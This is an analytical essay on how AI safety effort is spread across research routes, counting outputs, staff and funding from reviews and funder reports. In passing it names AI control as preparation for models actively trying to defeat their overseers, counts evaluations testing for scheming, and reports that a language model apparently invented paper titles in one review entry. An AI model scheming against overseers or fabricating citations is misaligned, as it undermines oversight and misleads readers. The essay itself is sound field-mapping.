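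Publications are easy to find and sort, but some routes produce far more of them than others. A study of a model's internal workings becomes a paper, while a briefing for a senator usually doesn't, and a developer may keep a new monitor secret.

Comparing routes by funding accounts for computing power as well as salaries, but organizations often announce several years of funding at once, and developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety. A large budget may also just mean the work is expensive, since a team that trains models needs far more money than one that writes proofs.

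### How much would be enough

Giving each route an equal share is the simplest benchmark, but a poor one, because the result depends on how someone draws the categories. Splitting "methods for developers" into interpretability and training methods would give the same work two shares instead of one.

Funders more often ask where the next dollar or researcher would do the most good. A common simplification is that each doubling of spending on a route adds the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

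importance of the route / current spending on it

Suppose route A matters five times as much as route B and receives $200 million a year, while B receives $20 million. Importance divided by funding is 5/200 = 0.025 for A and 1/20 = 0.05 for B, so the next dollar does twice as much good in B. B's advantage shrinks as its funding grows and disappears at $40 million a year.

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, uses similar reasoning about animals. Dickens guesses that AI aligned with human wishes has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on this problem receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so Dickens concludes that the next dollar would do more good there. But this reasoning makes any route with very little funding look attractive, including one that has little funding because nobody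 has found anything useful to do.

A funder can also state its judgment directly. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical research proposals, describes 21 research areas. It puts a star on those the funder is especially eager to support and a dagger on those where applicants face a high bar.

The last benchmark is how well the routes cover different possible futures. Suppose there is a 60% chance that existing alignment methods will work if developers apply them properly, and a 40% chance that only a new theory would help. A funder has ten equal grants to make. If every grant to a route did as much good as the one before, giving all ten to existing methods would have the highest expected benefit, but it would do nothing to help if only a new theory would work. With the diminishing returns described above, the best split is six grants to existing methods and four to new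 theory. The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than they seem to, provided the funder believes that returns diminish.

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety provides some of the information this benchmark needs. It labels many research agendas by the case they are meant for. Routine alignment training is for the average case, where deception is hard for models and problems appear gradually. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is for a pessimistic case. AI control, which assumes the model is actively trying to defeat its overseers, is for the worst case.

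### Counting the 2025 Shallow Review

The group's latest edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025 into research agendas. Adding up the papers and posts listed under each agenda gives these totals.

| Group of agendas | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling current models' behavior | 222 | 29% |
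| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Aligning several AI systems, or AI with many people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The theory group includes agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and decision-making), corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction) and research on how an AI's concepts relate to human ones. Moving the 13 outputs on systems designed to be safe into this group would raise its share only to about 10%. Interpretability has three times as many outputs as theory, and small changes to the categories would not make theory the larger group.

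The work within each group varies a lot. Of the 183 evaluation outputs, 57 are attacks on current models to see what goes wrong, while only seven test for scheming. In interpretability, 44 outputs concern a single technique, sparse coding, which tries to break a model's activity into separate concepts.

These are counts of agendas, not routes, and one agenda can serve several routes. To count routes instead, someone would have to read the outputs and label them by intended user. The review also omits most work on policy and standards, so it can't show whether the field does too much technical research compared with rule-writing.

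Its compilers say they spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They also say they mostly captured work on problems that researchers already know how to write papers about, which puts early theory at a disadvantage. One piece of work can appear under several agendas. The agendas list 772 outputs in total, but the compilers say about 700 links made it into the review, so some of the difference is probably duplication.

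A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry in the review, found that all three outputs listed there had correct links but invented titles. A critique listed in the same entry did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. The count of three is still correct because the links led to real work, but the errors are a reason to check a sample of links before relying on the review for a decision.

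An area's share also depends on which publications are counted. A language model sorted the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 by research area. It classed 657 of them, or 28%, as interpretability, which is close to that area's share in the Shallow Review. It classed only 27, or about 1%, as agent foundations and nine as AI control. Researchers in these two areas often publish reports and forum posts instead, so counting only conference papers greatly understates how much work they do.

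### Counting staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Its author made what they call an intuitive guess after looking at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

Totaled by category, the organizations had 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, and 12 in theory, including four at the Alignment Research Center. The ratio of interpretability to theory is about 10 to 1 by staff, compared with 3 to 1 by outputs. Much of the difference is probably due to theorists who work alone or in university departments, since their papers are counted but they don't appear in a list of organizations.

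The categories are rough. The analysis puts each organization in one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although many of them work on other things. Without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 people, still almost seven times as many as theory. Google DeepMind is in a miscellaneous category with training programs such as MATS.

The total may also be too low. One commenter noted that the author's figures for past years keep rising as new organizations are found, and inferred that the current count might omit a third to a half of the field. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the rise.

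The estimates differ most on how many safety staff work at AI developers. The analysis counts a total of 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work, "in some sense", on routine alignment, which means adjusting a trained model until its outputs are acceptable. If that figure replaced the 90, about half of all technical safety staff would be doing this one kind of work. The Shallow Review lists only 18 outputs for it, so it would look like a minor agenda to a reader who judged by publications.

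Whether these 500 people belong in the count depends on what the count is for. The same training that makes a model safer also makes it more pleasant to use, so developers would pay for much of it even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. Donors looking for gaps can therefore ignore most of this work. But someone using the cover benchmark should include these people. With them included, by far the largest group is preparing for the average case.

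### Money and demand

Funding is growing much faster than staff. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, lists 11 funders and their estimated giving, which totals about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The field growth analysis put staff growth at 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for the rest. If those rates have continued, philanthropic funding per person has risen from about $0.5 million to $1.3 million in a year.

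No public source divides these totals by route, but individual grants give some idea of the split. METR raised about $71 million in six months. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which specializes in AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 for the group's research on AI trends.

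Resolution's $160 million is larger than all three combined. Some of it is conditional or will pay for automation rather than theory. Even with that caveat, theory is no longer the smallest of the main technical areas by funding, as it was by any measure in 2025. More theory groups are also appearing. One is RESI, a new institute with founders from cryptography and other fields, which aims to define safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyze before release. Anyone who moved into theory because the 2025 staff figures made it look neglected should check whether it still is, since many others have seen the same figures.

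Applications show researchers' demand for funding. The Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, or about one in 13. This doesn't prove that the field needed more money for such work, because many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

Funders complain of the opposite problem, a shortage of good applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that the funder has received no good applications to fill many critical gaps. Filling them means finding a suitable person and persuading them to start something, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals. The team had to close an open call to make room for this work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people work as AI safety grantmakers. If 60 people had to distribute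 $1.8 billion a year, each would be responsible for $30 million, and the easiest way to spend that much is to enlarge existing organizations. Routes with established organizations could therefore keep growing even if every funder preferred the neglected ones.

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 funding counted in the bulletin and expects to provide about 56% of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to provide another $250 million. Stan points out that the next wave of donations depends on the value of AI companies, which ties the budgets of independent investigators to the value of the companies they investigate.

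Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent cited Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would hurt most routes at once, however evenly funders had divided their money among them. It might also slow AI development and make the work less urgent.

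### The dispute over evaluations

People disagree most sharply about whether evaluations, and the if-then commitments they were meant to support, are over- or under-represented. Oliver Habryka estimated that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding moved to plans of this kind, and called this the decision that most affected where people went to work.

Beth Barnes replied that METR had taken very little experienced technical talent, saying that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant then named 14 METR staff who had been around the field for years and would probably have done related work elsewhere if they hadn't joined. Barnes answered case by case that some had been grantmakers, some had come straight from university, and some had worked on policy.

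The two sides were counting different people. Barnes meant full-time technical researchers, while Habryka thinks technical safety work is among the less valuable things for an extra person to do, and cares more about generalists, founders and communicators. METR could have taken few technical researchers but many of the people Habryka cares more about.

Barnes also named 30 people at Anthropic with several years of technical safety experience, and expected to be wrong about two or so of them. Habryka agreed that METR took fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but said METR and Apollo came next. Others objected that most people in AI safety work on neither evaluations nor if-then commitments, and that both organizations had changed strategy at least a year earlier.

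The staff figures allow a rough test of Habryka's 60% estimate. The field growth analysis counts about 980 technical and non-technical people outside the developers. The 100 who work on evaluations are about 10% of them. Adding everyone in the governance category, including many who had nothing to do with if-then commitments, brings the share to 31%. The comparison isn't exact, because Habryka was estimating how much talent and money had moved, not how many people were in place in 2025. Still, 60% looks too high for staff. His case is stronger for prestige and new organizations, which a headcount doesn't measure.

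### Work that reviewers call neglected

In a review that identifies 77 organizations, Dickens argues that the field does too much research and too little to get the results into law. According to the review's summary, prepared by Rethink Priorities, implementation receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one. Dickens's top four recommended projects include talking to policymakers about extinction risk and drafting legislation.

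Dickens spent three months on the review, has no background in policy, and looked closely at only two areas, advocacy and animal welfare. The review therefore can't show that these areas are more neglected than ones Dickens left out. Its argument for them also depends on a belief that advanced AI may arrive soon, since research takes longer than advocacy to produce results.

The estimate of three researchers per advocate holds up fairly well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 79 people in advocacy, 161 in non-technical research and 223 in governance. The estimate falls between the two ratios these figures give, which are about two researchers per advocate, or about five if governance staff count as researchers.

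Money for advocacy has since grown. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 election cycle. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it received no new donations in the third quarter. Persuading politicians is therefore less neglected than it was when Dickens wrote. But campaign money only helps elect people who might vote for a safety law. Someone still has to write the law, and an agency needs staff to enforce it.

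Other reviewers point to these later steps. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* asks for technical studies of how a government would enforce limits on computing power and how auditors could verify facts about a model without making it less secure. The author sees room for more of this work even though interest has grown. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a broader call for founders, promises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

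Checking whether developers use safety methods and keep their promises may be the most neglected area. The field growth analysis lists one organization in its watchdog category, with one employee. Another organization, with five people, supports whistleblowers. Evaluators do some of this checking, but they check some companies more than others. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one of OpenAI's risk experiments. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting so much scrutiny, but outsiders know less about companies that invite less.

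A new group could begin by reading every public system card and recording which outside methods each developer reports using, on which models, and whether the same methods appear in the next card. This record would help with almost every route, because funders could see which kinds of work developers adopt.

The table combines these measures. It leaves out three routes for which no source gives figures: strengthening norms, gaining time, and sharing information between developers. The last two rows are steps that several routes depend on.

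| Route or step | How crowded | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build methods for developers to adopt | Most crowded | Over 500 staff on routine alignment; most of the Shallow Review's outputs outside evaluations | Firm on effort, weak on how much developers adopt |
| Inform developers' decisions | Crowded | 183 evaluation outputs; 100 staff in evaluations; METR's $71 million | Moderate, because evaluations also serve other routes |
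| Train researchers | Well filled | About 60 staff at three programs; Kairos's $50 million | Moderate; several programs are missing from the staff count |
| Give warning evidence | Growing quickly | 79 advocacy staff in 2025; $48 million on elections | Weak; the figures mix evidence with campaigning |
| Achieve a theoretical breakthrough | Thin in staff, no longer thin in money | 12 staff and 65 outputs in 2025; Resolution's $160 million | Moderate, but changing fast |
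| Help write rules and standards | Many researchers, few drafters | Dickens's review; two staff at AI Standards Labs | Weak; nobody has counted drafters |
| Have AI do alignment research | Unclear | 37 outputs on using AI to align AI; Resolution's investment | Weak; most of the work is inside developers |
| Persuade governments to halt | Thin | 35 staff at Pause AI, ControlAI and MIRI in 2025 | Moderate |
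| Step: enforce rules | Thin | 50 staff at the EU's AI Office and 10 at the US center in 2025 | Moderate; the agencies may have grown |
| Step: check adoption and promises | Nearly empty | One watchdog employee; METR's reviews mostly cover Anthropic | Moderate; some evaluators do this part-time |
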